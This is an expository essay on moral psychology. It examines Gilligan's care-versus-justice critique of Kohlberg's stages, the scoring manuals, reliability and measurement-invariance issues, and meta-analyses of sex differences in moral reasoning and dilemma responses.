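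Under Lyons's scheme, four of Amy's five points concern care, and that 80 per cent is enough for a care focus by Gilligan's criterion. If a coder decided that borrowing money was a practical suggestion and not a moral one, three of the remaining four would concern care, which is exactly 75 per cent. But Lyons's scheme would not show whether Amy reasons about care well for an 11-year-old. Neither instrument measures both which frame she uses and how advanced her reasoning is within it.

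Gilligan suggests that the interviewer was asking whether Heinz should steal the drug or let his wife die, while Amy was considering whether stealing was a good way for him to help her. As the interviewer kept repeating the questions, Amy became less confident and her answers more constrained.

A critic could reasonably object that Amy did not accept the terms of the story, in which Heinz had already tried to borrow the money and the druggist had refused to let him pay later. She proposed a loan and a conversation but did not say what Heinz should do if both failed, and real moral problems sometimes leave only bad choices. This omission does not show that she could not have dealt with such a choice. An interviewer could have found out by accepting her proposal and asking what Heinz should do if the druggist still said no.

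### A second manual

Amy and Jake took part in a Harvard project by Gilligan, Sharry Langdale, Lyons and Michael Murphy, which the team reported in 1982. Its 144 participants were eight males and eight females at each of nine ages, from early childhood to about 60. Two males and two females at each age, 36 people, gave more intensive interviews. Lyons used these interviews to develop her coding scheme, so unlike Kohlberg's manual, it drew on equal numbers of males and females and on people's own conflicts.

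When Lyons applied the scheme to the real-life conflicts, she found that females relied mainly on care and males mainly on justice. Rothbart and colleagues report that in her study, 36 per cent of the males raised no care considerations and 37 per cent of the females raised no justice considerations. Among the Oregon students, by contrast, only 4 per cent used a single orientation on any particular question, and all of them used both during the interview.

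Some of the contrast comes from procedure. Rothbart and colleagues asked three questions, while Lyons reported on one, so their students had more chances to raise both orientations. They also counted a statement under both orientations if it contained both ideas, as in "You shouldn't get involved if you don't care about the person". This double coding makes fewer people appear purely concerned with care or justice than a method that forces every statement into one category.

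The intensive sample was also too small for firm conclusions about the sexes. It included at most 18 males, so 36 per cent is about six people. With two males and two females at each age, one unusual participant could reverse the result for an age group. Lyons acknowledged that the project had selected people for high intelligence, education and social class. Her work is better evidence that trained coders can identify care reasoning than of how common that reasoning is.

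### What the 1987 edition changed

Kohlberg's team was revising its scoring manual during the same years. Kohlberg and Lawrence Walker, a psychologist who reviewed the studies of sex differences, argued that older scoring systems had been too insensitive and had made it appear that women tended to score at stage 3 and men at stage 4. If so, a better manual might remove the difference without adding a new moral orientation to the theory.

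Rupp (1996), in *An analysis of adolescent male and female responses to Kohlberg's moral interview*, tested how revising the scoring manual affected results. She interviewed 35 girls and 35 boys aged 14 to 18 and scored their answers with the 1979 manual, without knowing which came from girls. Several years later she scored the same answers with the 1987 edition, which added some criterion judgments and revised others. The stage changed for 48 per cent of the students. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.73, where 1 would mean perfect agreement in ranking.

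Rupp found that the revision changed the scores of about 20 of the 35 boys (57 per cent) and 14 of the 35 girls (40 per cent). One would expect the opposite pattern if scoring under the old manual had been wrong mainly for girls, although a gap of six students could easily be chance. The percentages also include both rises and falls, so they do not show that girls gained from the revision.

The largest changes involved stage 3 and the transition from stage 2 to stage 3, close to where Gilligan placed Amy. How a scorer read the early forms of interpersonal concern evidently depended a good deal on the edition of the manual. But some scores may have changed because Rupp's own judgment had changed in the several years between scorings. To separate the two effects, she would have needed to rescore some interviews with the 1979 edition as well.

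Adding criterion judgments can help scorers match more answers and distinguish stages more accurately, but the new judgments still belong to the existing stages. A scorer with a longer list might place Amy at stage 3 with more confidence and still have no way to record that she framed the problem differently from Jake.

### Kohlberg's reply

Kohlberg answered Gilligan at length in a 1983 restatement of his theory, written with Charles Levine and Alexandra Hewer. They accepted that his stages did not cover all of morality. They said the dilemmas and the manual measured the development of justice reasoning, and that Gilligan's work on care usefully enlarged the moral domain. But they denied that this limited scope made the test biased against women, since a test of one ability is not unfair merely because it leaves out others.

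They also thought, unlike her, that care mostly concerns special relationships, such as those with family and friends, and supplements the justice that people owe to everyone. Kohlberg did not accept that care and justice develop along two separate paths.

The reply is a large concession, because Kohlberg had presented his scale as a measure of moral development in general. Anyone who read a stage 3 score as a sign of moral immaturity was following that description. If the scale measures only justice reasoning, a low score shows only that someone's justice reasoning is undeveloped. It would then also be harder to explain why scorers should give a care answer any stage. A care answer does not show that someone reasons poorly about justice, so scorers should treat an answer like Amy's as insufficient evidence and ask again, instead of placing it at stage 2 or 3.

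Gilligan wanted care to be a way of defining the whole moral problem, including problems between strangers, rather than an addition alongside justice. In her 1987 essay, she argued that people who start from justice recast care as mercy that softens a rule, a special duty to one's family, or generosity beyond what duty requires. Each of these keeps the justice frame, in which separate individuals have claims that must be balanced.

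The women she interviewed provide some support for this. The 25-year-old at the third level applied her concern about hurt to Heinz and the druggist, though she had no relationship with either, which shows that a person can extend care beyond the people close to her. Interviews can't settle the philosophical question of whether care can then resolve conflicts without relying on justice.

### Testing the care levels

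Gilligan's objection to the scoring also holds only if some care reasoning is more mature than other care reasoning. Her later research moved towards moral orientation and did not follow women through the three levels. The psychologist Eva Skoe turned the levels into the Ethic of Care Interview, a measure that other researchers could use.

In this interview, people describe a conflict of their own and respond to three set dilemmas, about an unplanned pregnancy, an unfaithful marriage and a parent who needs care. Scorers place each answer at one of Gilligan's three levels or at one of the two transitions between them. The interview lets people talk about their own conflicts, as Gilligan's method does, and its set dilemmas make answers comparable, as Kohlberg's do. It also measures maturity, which Lyons's scheme does not.

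Researchers can also give it to men. Sochting studied care reasoning and helpful behaviour in 90 undergraduates at Simon Fraser University in Canada. She tested whether sex-role orientation, or how far people see themselves as conventionally masculine or feminine, predicts their care reasoning better than their sex does. The question assumes that men can vary in their level of care as women do. Gilligan could not examine this in her study of pregnant women.

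Skoe and James Marcia found that women with a more developed sense of identity tended to score higher on the interview. This supports the levels somewhat, but less than it may seem to, because Gilligan described the move to the third level partly as a change in how a woman sees herself. Some link between care scores and identity therefore follows from the definition.

To test the sequence, researchers have to interview the same people repeatedly and check whether they move from self-concern to self-sacrifice and then to caring for both others and themselves. A person who went straight from the first level to the third would count against Gilligan's order, as would many people moving backwards. Longitudinal studies with the Ethic of Care Interview have followed a few dozen young people at a time, over two to four years of late adolescence or professional training. That is long enough to see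 whether scores rise, but probably too short to see many people pass through all three levels.

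## Why reliability and sequence tests did not reveal the omission

Kohlberg's stages were tested over a longer period than Gilligan's levels. In 1983 Anne Colby, Kohlberg, John Gibbs and Marcus Lieberman reported the 20-year study of 58 boys. They checked whether coders agreed about the scores, whether each person reasoned at the same stage across dilemmas, and whether people moved through the stages in order. The stages did well on all three checks, but a theory can do so and still omit a moral orientation.

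### Agreement, consistency and order

Crain describes the agreement between coders as high, and Elm and Weber (1994), in *Measuring Moral Judgment*, consider the reliability figures well within acceptable limits. A score therefore depends little on who assigns it. But coders can agree because the manual is clear, even if it is wrong. Two coders who follow the same manual may both read Amy's worry about jail as a stage 2 fear of punishment.

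Efforts to improve agreement can make an omission harder to find. If coders disagree about an unusual answer, it may not belong in any existing category. Researchers who add a rule for scoring such answers restore agreement but lose a sign that a category may be missing. Elm and Weber credit the later manual's clearer distinctions and additional examples with reducing variation between scorers. Counting the answers that coders could not match to any category would have been more useful for finding a missing orientation.

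The second check tested consistency. Across nine dilemmas, people reasoned at their most common stage about two-thirds of the time, which is some evidence that the stages are general ways of thinking and not just reactions to particular stories. But the dilemmas were alike in form, each setting one value against another, as the Heinz story sets life against law. Someone who approached all of them through care might score at stage 3 each time, and those scores would count as evidence that stage 3 is a coherent way of thinking. Researchers can detect a shift of orientation, like the one the Oregon students made between the Heinz dilemma and physical intimacy, only if they ask about both kinds of problem.

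The order of the stages was harder to confirm. In two earlier longitudinal studies, researchers retested teenagers every three years. Most stayed at the same stage or moved up one, but some seemed to skip a stage and others fell back. Kohlberg already thought that his first manual relied too heavily on what people talked about instead of how they reasoned, so he revised the scoring and, to some extent, the stages. After writing the new manual from seven boys' interviews, his team tested the sequence on the other 51. Nobody skipped a stage, and three people (about 6 per cent) showed signs of falling back. Four other longitudinal studies had similar results, though in two of them more people fell back, up to 15 per cent.

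This test can detect only skipped stages and regressions, since the theory allows people to stop at any stage. Suppose a man always puts other people's needs first at 20, and by 35 has learned to include his own. A coder might score him at stage 3 both times. Kohlberg would conclude that the man had stopped developing, whereas Gilligan would say that he had moved up a level.

If someone reasoned about law at stage 4 and later came to frame problems in terms of care, a coder might record a fall to stage 3, which would count as a failure of the stage sequence. Researchers would have to reread the interviews to find out whether the person's reasoning had become worse or had changed orientation. Kohlberg's team found only three apparent falls among 51 males, so it had little reason to do so.

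The overall pattern also gave the researchers little reason to doubt their account of stage 3. In Macmillan's *Changes in moral reasoning from age 10 to 24*, a textbook chart of the 1983 data, stage 3 reasoning rises and then falls, while stage 4 reasoning increases steadily. Most of these males seem to have moved on from stage 3. If males rarely focus on care, few of them would have stayed at stage 3 because they were developing a mature form of care.

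### A test that covers only part of its subject

In psychology, construct underrepresentation is a test's failure to cover part of what it is supposed to measure. If a maths exam contained only algebra, the examiners might still agree about the marks, pupils who did well on one question might do well on the others, and marks might rise with each year of schooling. These results would not reveal that the exam left out geometry. The omission matters only because the school calls it a maths exam, since it could be a good test of algebra.

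Kohlberg defended his scale similarly, replying to Gilligan that it measured justice reasoning. His later followers also narrowed their claims. *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) says that theories like Kohlberg's are most useful for "macromorality", which concerns a society's institutions, rules and roles. It distinguishes this from "micromorality", which concerns everyday face-to-face relations.

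Elm and Weber cite comparisons with the Defining Issues Test (DIT) as support for Kohlberg's interview. In the DIT, James Rest's questionnaire version of Kohlberg's approach, people rate and rank ready-made statements about a dilemma instead of explaining their own reasons. Agreement between the two tests is weak evidence that either covers all of morality, because three of the DIT's six dilemmas are Kohlberg's and its statements represent stages adapted from his.

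Rest also needed a reference point for very high scores. According to the University of Alabama's *About the DIT*, he anchored the top of the measure on professionals in political science and philosophy, who had obtained the highest scores. They are a sensible choice if the test concerns rights and institutions, but he had no reason to expect them to reason best about care as well.

Researchers have to write questions about care before they can test whether it can be measured reliably. *The moral justification scale* describes a questionnaire with two stories about justice, two about care and two that combine them, and reports a Cronbach's alpha of 0.75 for care and 0.64 for justice. This statistic normally lies between 0 and 1, and is higher when people's answers to a set of questions vary together. When people retook the questionnaire about two weeks later, their new scores correlated with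 their first scores at 0.61 for care and 0.69 for justice. Care therefore seems about as measurable as justice once a test includes it, although these figures do not show whether some care reasoning is more mature than other care reasoning.

### What must be equal before groups can be compared

A scale has measurement invariance if it measures the same thing in the same way in different groups. Researchers usually express this with a factor model, which for each question is:

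x = intercept + loading × trait + error

Here *x* is a person's score on one dilemma, and the trait is what the researcher wants to measure, such as how advanced someone's justice reasoning is. The loading is how much the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected score when the trait is zero, so a group with a higher intercept gets higher expected scores for the same reasoning. The error covers everything else that affects the answer.

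To compare two groups' average scores, researchers need the loadings and intercepts to be equal in both. The groups can differ in the trait, since that is the difference researchers are looking for. The errors must average zero in each group but can vary more in one group, unless the researchers also want to compare how widely the raw scores are spread.

Suppose a boy and a girl both have a trait level of 4, and the loading is 1 for both sexes. The intercept is 0 for boys but −0.5 for girls, because girls mention care more often and the manual gives less credit for it. The boy's expected score is 4 and the girl's is 3.5, so she appears half a stage behind although her justice reasoning is equally advanced. Now suppose both intercepts are 0 but the girls' loading is 0.8. At a trait level of 2, a girl's expected score is 1.6, which is 0.4 below a boy's. At a level of 4, it is 3.2, which is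 0.8 below, so the scale underrates more advanced girls by a larger amount.

Researchers can detect an unequal intercept if it affects some dilemmas more than others. If girls score half a stage too low on the Heinz dilemma only, Heinz will stand out. But if they score half a stage too low on every dilemma, the results will look the same as if their justice reasoning really were half a stage lower. A uniform error of this kind is a serious possibility in Kohlberg's interview, because the dilemmas are similar and coders score them all with the same manual.

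The 1983 study could not compare the sexes because all its participants were male. Even a larger study of both sexes could not have revealed a missing topic, because researchers who test for invariance examine only the questions already in the test. If men and women responded to the Heinz story in exactly the same way, the researchers would still not know how either group thinks about caring for a sick parent.

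### How one dimension can hide another

An orientation can be hard to see even when a test includes it. Researchers often use principal components analysis to find out how many dimensions they need to describe a set of scores. The first component is the weighted combination of scores that varies most between people. Suppose a test gives each person a justice score and a care score, the two are uncorrelated, and their variances are 1 and 0.05. The covariance matrix, which lists the variances on the diagonal and the covariances elsewhere, is:

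| | Justice | Care |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | 1 | 0 |
| Care | 0 | 0.05 |

The first component is the justice score, which accounts for 1 / (1 + 0.05), or about 95 per cent, of the total variance. A researcher could easily conclude that the test measures one thing and treat the rest as noise. In another sample, where justice and care both have a variance of 1, the first component accounts for only half, and the researcher would see two dimensions. The questions are the same, but people in the second sample differ more from one another in care.

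Variance tends to be low when an orientation is rare, but low variance does not mean that people care little, because it would also be low if everyone cared a great deal. If a researcher scores people 1 for having a care focus and 0 for not having one, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion who have it. At the illustrative rates used earlier, 2 per cent of males and 17.5 per cent of a half-female population have a care focus, so the variance is about 0.02 among males and 0.14 in the mixed group, about seven times as large.

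A researcher can avoid the problem by rescaling each score to a variance of 1 before the analysis. The first component then accounts for half the variance in both samples. But this works only if the test produces a care score, which Kohlberg's test did not.

### Testing the order on other people

Other researchers tested whether the order of the stages held outside Kohlberg's sample. An early study of the DIT had supported that order, but its oldest participants were 25 male seminary students and 15 male doctoral students of moral philosophy. Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (1984), in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, suspected that these men were unusually sensitive to moral dilemmas because of their vocation, not their age. They repeated the analysis with 234 people in three equal age groups. Their adults were mostly graduate students of education, who were more representative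 than the seminarians and philosophers but still not a cross-section of the public.

If the stages form a sequence, scores for neighbouring stages should correlate more strongly than scores for distant ones, and the stages and age groups should each fall in order on a single scale. Hofmann and colleagues found no clear order. The DIT divides stage 5 into two parts, and one came out below stage 2. The oldest and youngest groups had almost the same average position on the scale. The researchers thought the DIT might not be measuring moral judgment properly, and did not treat the result as a refutation of Kohlberg's theory.

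Their data also show why a dominant dimension is hard to interpret. The first component accounted for about 54 per cent of the variance, and scores for all six stages contributed to it in the same direction. People who rated statements from one stage highly tended to rate the others highly too. The component may therefore partly reflect how generous people are with ratings rather than how they reason.

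Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001), in *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, tested the order more directly. They gave 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high school students nine statements justifying a choice in a dilemma, and asked them to sort these from simplistic to wise, whether or not they agreed with the choice. The statements came from Kohlberg's manual and represented stages 1 to 5 and the transitions between them. Each student did this three times, with arguments against stealing the drug, about keeping a promise, and for saving a life.

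| Sample | Number | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order |
|---|---|---|
| Russian students, average age 14 | 103 | 0.34 |
| Russian students, average age 16 | 93 | 0.42 |
| Dutch students, 1999 | 278 | 0.53 |
| Dutch students, 1998 | 275 | 0.59 |

No other order of the stages fitted the results better overall. The Dutch students' rankings rose clearly up to stage 4 and the Russians' up to stage 3, with little clear order above that. Boom and colleagues expected this, because they thought people can see the weaknesses of reasoning they have outgrown but cannot reliably rank reasoning beyond their own. Individuals varied widely, and only two of the 749 students gave the same ranking all three times. The researchers could not rule out that the difference between stages 4 and 5 is partly political, with conservatives favouring one and liberals the other.

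This is good evidence for the lower part of Kohlberg's sequence, and it does not come only from males, since 445 of the 553 Dutch students were women. However, it is evidence that people regard later stages as wiser, which does not establish that they pass through the stages in that order. The longitudinal studies are better evidence for that. Together, the results make it plausible that the order is real within justice reasoning, at least up to stage 4, even if the theory is an incomplete account of moral development.

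The sorting task could not settle whether mature care belongs below stage 4, because the students could rank only the statements they received. Researchers could add statements from Gilligan's third level, such as an argument that Heinz should try to avoid hurting anyone, including himself. If students ranked these alongside stage 4 or 5 statements, Kohlberg's order could remain unchanged, but coders could no longer justify placing all concern for relationships at stage 3.

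## What the studies of women and men found

### Stage scores

The belief that women stop at stage 3 while men go on to stage 4 came from a few early studies. In 1968 Haan, Smith and Block published scores for 510 university students and Peace Corps volunteers; 41 per cent of the women and 23 per cent of the men were at stage 3. The participants had written their answers on a questionnaire, so no interviewer could ask what they meant, and Haan later noted that some of the scoring might be wrong.

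Constance Holstein tested 106 married people in their early forties, then again three years later. She scored them on a scale from 100 (all stage 1) to 500 (all stage 5). The husbands averaged 409 and the wives 366, a gap of less than half a stage, and the difference was not significant at the second test. Nearly all the husbands had careers in business, management or the professions, while only 6 per cent of the wives had jobs.

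In a 1984 review, which Larrabee reprints, Lawrence Walker collected the studies that had compared the sexes on Kohlberg's interview. He found 108 samples with about 8,000 participants.

| Age group | Samples | Reported sex differences | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childhood and early adolescence | 41 | 6 | Five favoured girls; one was a statistical mistake |
| Late adolescence and youth | 46 | 10 | Four favoured males, one favoured females, five were doubtful or depended on something else |
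| Adulthood | 21 | 4 | All favoured men |

Only eight of the 108 samples clearly favoured males, but Walker found four of those eight among the 21 adult samples. By chance alone, about one comparison in 40 should come out significantly in men's favour, or about half a sample in 21. Men therefore probably did score higher in some of these adult groups.

He thought the reason was education and work. In an Indian study the men were all self-employed professionals and most of the women were housewives, much as in Holstein's sample. Most of the mothers in another of the four samples were also housewives. Where men and women had comparable schooling and jobs, he found no difference. Kohlberg had predicted this when he attributed women's lower scores to a lack of opportunity.

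The results also depended on the scoring manual. Holstein scored her interviews twice, by an older method and a newer one. The men's most common stage was 4 both times, but the women's rose from 3 to 4. Walker cited this as evidence against the older scoring. It also supports part of Gilligan's complaint, because it means Kohlberg's own scoring rules underrated women for some years.

Walker then combined the results statistically. He converted each study's result into a *z* score, which is positive if men did better, and used the formula:

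Z = (sum of the *z* scores) / √(number of results)

The combined *z* was 0.73, far short of significance. But many researchers had reported "no difference" without giving figures, and Walker entered these results as exactly zero, which could hide small differences. For example, four results with a *z* of 2 combine to 8/√4 = 4, which is very strong evidence of a difference. Adding 60 zeros reduces the combined *z* to 8/√64 = 1, which is not significant. Walker argued that the bias ran the other way, because researchers who find no sex difference often do not mention it.

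### Baumrind's objections

Diana Baumrind, whose study of San Francisco Bay area families Walker had used, published a critique in 1986 that Larrabee also reprints. She argued that only the adults mattered, since Gilligan's charge concerned who reaches the higher stages. Studies of adults made up just 16 per cent of those in Walker's combined analysis, where girls' early lead could offset men's later lead. She also noted that none of the adult samples of 30 people or fewer showed a difference between the sexes, while four of the 11 larger ones did.

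Small samples are a weakness of Walker's count. Several of his samples had only 16 people. If men and women differed by 0.4 standard deviations, a comparison of eight men with eight women would detect the difference little more than 10 per cent of the time. Many non-significant results from samples this small are therefore compatible with a modest difference.

Baumrind also criticized a statistical test. Walker had listed the parents in Baumrind's own study as showing no sex difference, although she had reported one. The percentages below, calculated from her published counts, help explain the disagreement.

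| Most common stage | Mothers (158) | Fathers (145) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7% | 3% |
| 3 | 9% | 10% |
| 4 | 33% | 23% |
| 5 | 46% | 57% |
| 6 | 6% | 8% |

Walker used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two groups' cumulative percentages. The largest gap was at stage 4, where 49 per cent of the mothers and 35 per cent of the fathers scored at that stage or below. This gap of about 14 points was smaller than the nearly 16 needed for significance with groups of this size. But the test assumes that few people have identical scores, and in a stage theory almost everyone shares a score with many others, so the test is too likely to miss a real difference. Baumrind used a rank-based test and a finer version of the score, and found a significant difference in favour of men.

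She was probably right about the test. But she found almost equal shares of mothers and fathers at stage 3, which does not support the old belief about that stage. The sexes differed in how they were distributed between stages 4 and 5. Of the fathers, 64 per cent had at least a master's degree, compared with 26 per cent of the mothers. When she adjusted for education in a conventional analysis, the sex difference was no longer significant.

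Baumrind rejected that adjustment. In her sample, more education went with higher scores among men but hardly at all among women, so a single correction for both sexes was misleading. She also thought higher education teaches people the values of the Western intelligentsia, including a preference for abstract principles. If Kohlberg's upper stages reward those values, comparing only equally educated people removes the bias the researcher is looking for.

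This is a good objection to treating education as a nuisance variable, but it changes the complaint, since a test that rewards a university graduate's vocabulary is also unfair to men without degrees. Baumrind's results are a problem for Kohlberg's explanation too, because the mothers with jobs scored no higher than those without. Most of these women were well educated, though, and a job might make more difference for women with less schooling. Walker published a rejoinder directly after Baumrind's article.

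Studies that used Rest's questionnaire, the Defining Issues Test, provide some independent evidence, since Walker had left them out. Stephen Thoma combined these studies in 1986. In *The Gender Similarities Hypothesis* (2005), the psychologist Janet Hyde lists his result as a difference of 0.21 standard deviations across 56 reports of adolescents and adults, with women scoring slightly higher. This result does not show that women would have done equally well in an interview, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that women in general lag behind on Kohlberg's stages.

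### Care and justice reasoning

When critics cited Walker's review against her, Gilligan replied that they had missed her point. She had herself twice reported no sex difference on Kohlberg's measure. She wrote that educated women could reason about justice perfectly well when asked to, but that this did not show they would choose to frame a moral problem that way.

Jaffee and Hyde, in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* (2000), combined studies that had scored orientation directly. This was a meta-analysis, which means that they converted each study's result to a common scale and averaged them. The scale was the effect size *d*, the difference between two group means divided by the standard deviation:

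d = (mean for males − mean for females) / standard deviation within each sex

The effect sizes were −0.28 for care and 0.19 for justice, meaning that women used somewhat more care reasoning and men somewhat more justice reasoning. According to Hyde, the care figure came from 160 reports and the justice figure from 95.

Suppose that care scores follow a bell curve in each sex, with the same spread, and that women's curve lies 0.28 standard deviations higher. If Φ(*x*) is the proportion of a standard bell curve below *x*, then:

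- The two curves overlap by 2Φ(−0.28/2), or about 89 per cent.
- A randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man with a probability of Φ(0.28/√2), or about 58 per cent.
- About 61 per cent of women score above the average man, since Φ(0.28) is 0.61.

Anyone who guessed that the woman in a random pair of one woman and one man used more care reasoning would be wrong 42 times in 100. Hyde reports an overlap of 85 per cent for a *d* of 0.20. She divides the area the two curves share by the total area they cover, which gives a lower figure than dividing by the area under one curve. On her measure, a *d* of 0.28 gives an overlap of 80 per cent.

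A difference of this size is ordinary in psychology. W. W. Norton's *Methods Used to Study Sex/Gender Similarities and Differences* describes a 2015 synthesis of 106 meta-analyses of psychological traits that found an average difference of 0.21 between women and men. Gilligan's "different voice" is about as closely tied to sex as many traits that few people would call characteristically male or female.

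### Why single studies disagree

Results vary a great deal between studies. Jaffee and Hyde found that the study features they tested explained 16 per cent of the variation in the care results and 17 per cent in the justice results. Some of the remaining variation is bound to be chance. In a study of 25 men and 25 women, the size that Rothbart and colleagues used, a true difference of 0.28 could easily appear as anything from −0.28 (men ahead) to 0.84. Such a study would reach significance only about one time in six. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 200 people of each sex.

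Studies comparing women and men have produced different results, so it is unwise to rely on any one of them. In her reply, Gilligan cites a dissertation by Sharry Langdale, who coded the reasoning of 144 males and females matched for class and education and found significant differences in their use of justice and care. *Sex Differences in Moral Judgments?* tested Gilligan's theory with a different procedure. In that study, 101 college students read four dilemmas and rated the importance of 12 considerations, six from Kohlberg's account of postconventional reasoning and six from Gilligan's account of women's reasoning. The men and women did not reliably differ on either set.

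The two procedures may well measure different things. People may recognise the importance of a consideration on a printed list even if they would never have raised it themselves, just as many of the children in Johnston's fable study recognised a second solution after a hint. So men and women could agree about what matters and still differ in what they mention first. Gilligan's claim was mainly about how people choose to frame a moral problem, and a rating task largely removes that choice.

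Age may also matter as much as sex. In *The Effects of Gender and Maturation on Moral Reasoning Orientation*, Lavell (2002) compared 380 adults aged 23 to 85. Older adults differed from younger ones in their moral orientation, and gender made less difference than earlier researchers had supposed. Since Lavell studied everyone at one time, the older participants may have reasoned differently because of when they grew up rather than their age.

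### How many people have a care focus

The average difference of 0.28 can be consistent with Gilligan and Attanucci's finding that about a third of the women focused on care but almost none of the men did, because groups with similar averages can differ much more at the extremes. In a hypothetical sample of 100 men and 100 women, for example, each person's considerations might be 20, 50 or 80 per cent care.

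| Share of considerations about care | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 33 |
| 50% | 78 | 34 |
| 80% | 2 | 33 |

The men average 44.6 per cent and the women 50 per cent. The standard deviation within each sex averages about 19.5 points, so *d* is 5.4/19.5, or 0.28. Yet 33 women and only two men have a care focus. The averages are close because the women differ more from one another, with many at both ends of the range.

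The men in the example are mostly in the middle, but the actual study seems to have been different, since nearly all the men with a focus in Gilligan and Attanucci's study favoured justice. Suppose instead that 65 of the 100 men were at 20 per cent, 33 at 50 per cent and two at 80 per cent. Their average would fall to about 31 per cent, and *d* would rise to about 0.9, roughly three times the average that Jaffee and Hyde found. The small study therefore probably overstates the usual difference, or reflects something particular about its participants or procedure, such as letting each person choose which conflict to describe.

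If men and women are equally varied, a small shift in the average has much less effect on the extremes. If 2 per cent of men are above the cut-off for a care focus, a shift of 0.28 standard deviations puts 3.8 per cent of women above it, which is nearly twice the men's rate but far below a third.

### Later studies of moral judgment

Most later researchers have studied something other than care and justice reasoning. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011) is a meta-analysis of 19 studies of moral sensitivity, the ability to notice that a situation raises a moral issue. The average difference was 0.25 in favour of women, and neither the participants' level of education nor the choice of test explained why results varied between studies. The difference is close to the one found for care reasoning, and an orientation would first make a difference when people notice what is at stake.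 But a person can be sensitive to an injustice as well as to a need, so a high score does not imply a care orientation.

Another group of studies uses sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can prevent a larger harm by causing a smaller one. In one, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby crying, and participants are asked whether to smother the baby. Women refuse more often than men. A refusal could mean a person cares less about the total number of deaths or is more reluctant to do harm, and a single dilemma cannot show which.

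In 2015 Rebecca Friesdorf and her colleagues reanalysed 40 studies with 6,100 participants to separate these explanations, as Levesque (2015), in *Meta-analysis provides new insights on gender differences in responses to moral dilemmas*, reports. Their method, process dissociation, requires two kinds of dilemma. In one kind, as in the story about the baby, the harm brings about the better outcome. In the other it does not, so that concern for outcomes and reluctance to do harm both lead to refusal. If *B* is how often someone refuses in the first kind and *A* is how often they refuse in the second, then:

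concern for outcomes = A − B

reluctance to do harm = B / (1 − (A − B))

Suppose a man refuses to cause harm 40 per cent of the time when it would help and 80 per cent when it would not, while a woman refuses 50 and 90 per cent of the time. Both have a concern for outcomes of 0.4, the difference between their two rates. The man's reluctance to do harm is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67, and the woman's is 0.5/0.6, or 0.83. The researchers found a similar pattern, in which men and women weighed outcomes about equally but women were much more reluctant to cause harm.

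A woman might show that reluctance because she feels for the baby or because she thinks killing is always wrong. On Lyons's coding scheme, sympathy would count as care and an appeal to a rule would count as justice. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of studies that use a further refinement of the method, reports that women were more sensitive than men to moral norms in American, Chinese and Japanese samples. If anything, that makes the rule-based explanation more plausible.

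The differences are also smaller in some large samples. *Men, women…who cares?* gave about 10,800 people two dilemmas about a runaway trolley. In one, flipping a switch sacrifices one person to save several, and in the other, saving them requires pushing a man to his death. Men chose the sacrifice more often in both, but the association with sex was 0.05 and 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, below the usual minimum for a small effect. *Individual and Environmental Correlates of Adolescents’ Moral Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* found a larger difference between teenage boys and girls on the pushing dilemma, where 35 per cent of the boys and 22 per cent of the girls accepted the sacrifice, but no significant difference on the switch dilemma.

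Questionnaires about moral values come closer to Gilligan's subject. *Age, gender, and score distributions of moral foundations*, a recent study of American and British samples, found that women gave more weight to care (equivalent to a *d* of roughly 0.3 to 0.35). They also gave more weight to equality, which Gilligan placed in the justice orientation. Men gave more weight to loyalty, authority, and proportionality, the idea that people should get what they have earned. On these results, the sexes differ partly over which kind of fairness matters, which a simple contrast between male justice and female care leaves out.

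These were self-reports, and people may describe themselves in line with what others expect of their sex. Catherine Greeno and Eleanor Maccoby raise this problem in a chapter that Larrabee includes. In all 16 of the self-report studies they cite, women rated themselves as more empathic than men did. When researchers secretly watched whether people would help someone, women were generally no more likely to help than men. Most of those situations involved strangers, and Greeno and Maccoby suspected that a real difference might appear between friends, where most everyday helping takes place.

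### What follows for Kohlberg's sample

Equal stage scores cannot show that Kohlberg's interview covers care, since it may underrate both sexes equally. Gilligan's reply gives an example from interviews with Amy and Jake at 15, when each could discuss the Heinz dilemma in terms of both justice and care. Amy had learned to solve it in terms of justice and gained a full stage. Jake, who at 11 had compared the dilemma to a maths problem, now also considered how the druggist's and Heinz's circumstances and feelings might explain what they did, but this did not raise his score. The example involves only two teenagers, but it shows how the scale can overlook care reasoning in a boy as easily as in a girl.

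Small sex differences also do not mean that care is a minor part of morality. Men and women would score alike if both used care constantly, and most of the Oregon students of both sexes relied mainly on care when they discussed physical intimacy.

The small differences weaken the claim that Kohlberg missed the care orientation mainly because he left out girls. The earlier calculation for his 58 longitudinal participants assumed that 2 per cent of males and 33 per cent of females had a care focus. The table shows the same calculation with 3.8 per cent of females, the figure that follows from Jaffee and Hyde's average difference if scores vary equally within each sex.

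| Sample of 58 people | Expected number with a care focus | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| All male | 1.2 | 11% |
| Half-female population, 3.8% of females | 1.7 | 24% |
| Half-female population, 33% of females | 10 | more than 99% |

If the smaller difference is right, including girls would have added half a person with a care focus on average, and Kohlberg would probably still have heard from fewer than three. The true figure could lie between the last two rows, especially if women vary more than men. But the lower figure seems closer for dilemmas like Kohlberg's, since the Oregon women and men differed little on the Heinz story.

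Gilligan wrote in her reply that she needed "only one example" to show that a voice existed which psychologists had not represented. By that standard, one boy who reasoned mainly in terms of care would have been enough to show Kohlberg the same thing, if Kohlberg's questions had let the boy reason that way and Kohlberg had been willing to treat the answer as something other than an early stage of justice.

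## What appeared when other cultures and classes were studied

Kohlberg's first sample was all male, and it also came from a single American city in the 1950s. In 1974, three years before Gilligan's essay, the psychologist Elizabeth Simpson called research on moral development a case study in scientific cultural bias. In Crain's summary, she argued that Kohlberg had drawn his stage model from the Western philosophical tradition and applied it to other cultures without considering how far their moral outlooks differed. Crain thought she might be right. Researchers were reporting that people in traditional villages stopped at stage 3, and he wondered whether they went on developing in directions the stages did not cover.

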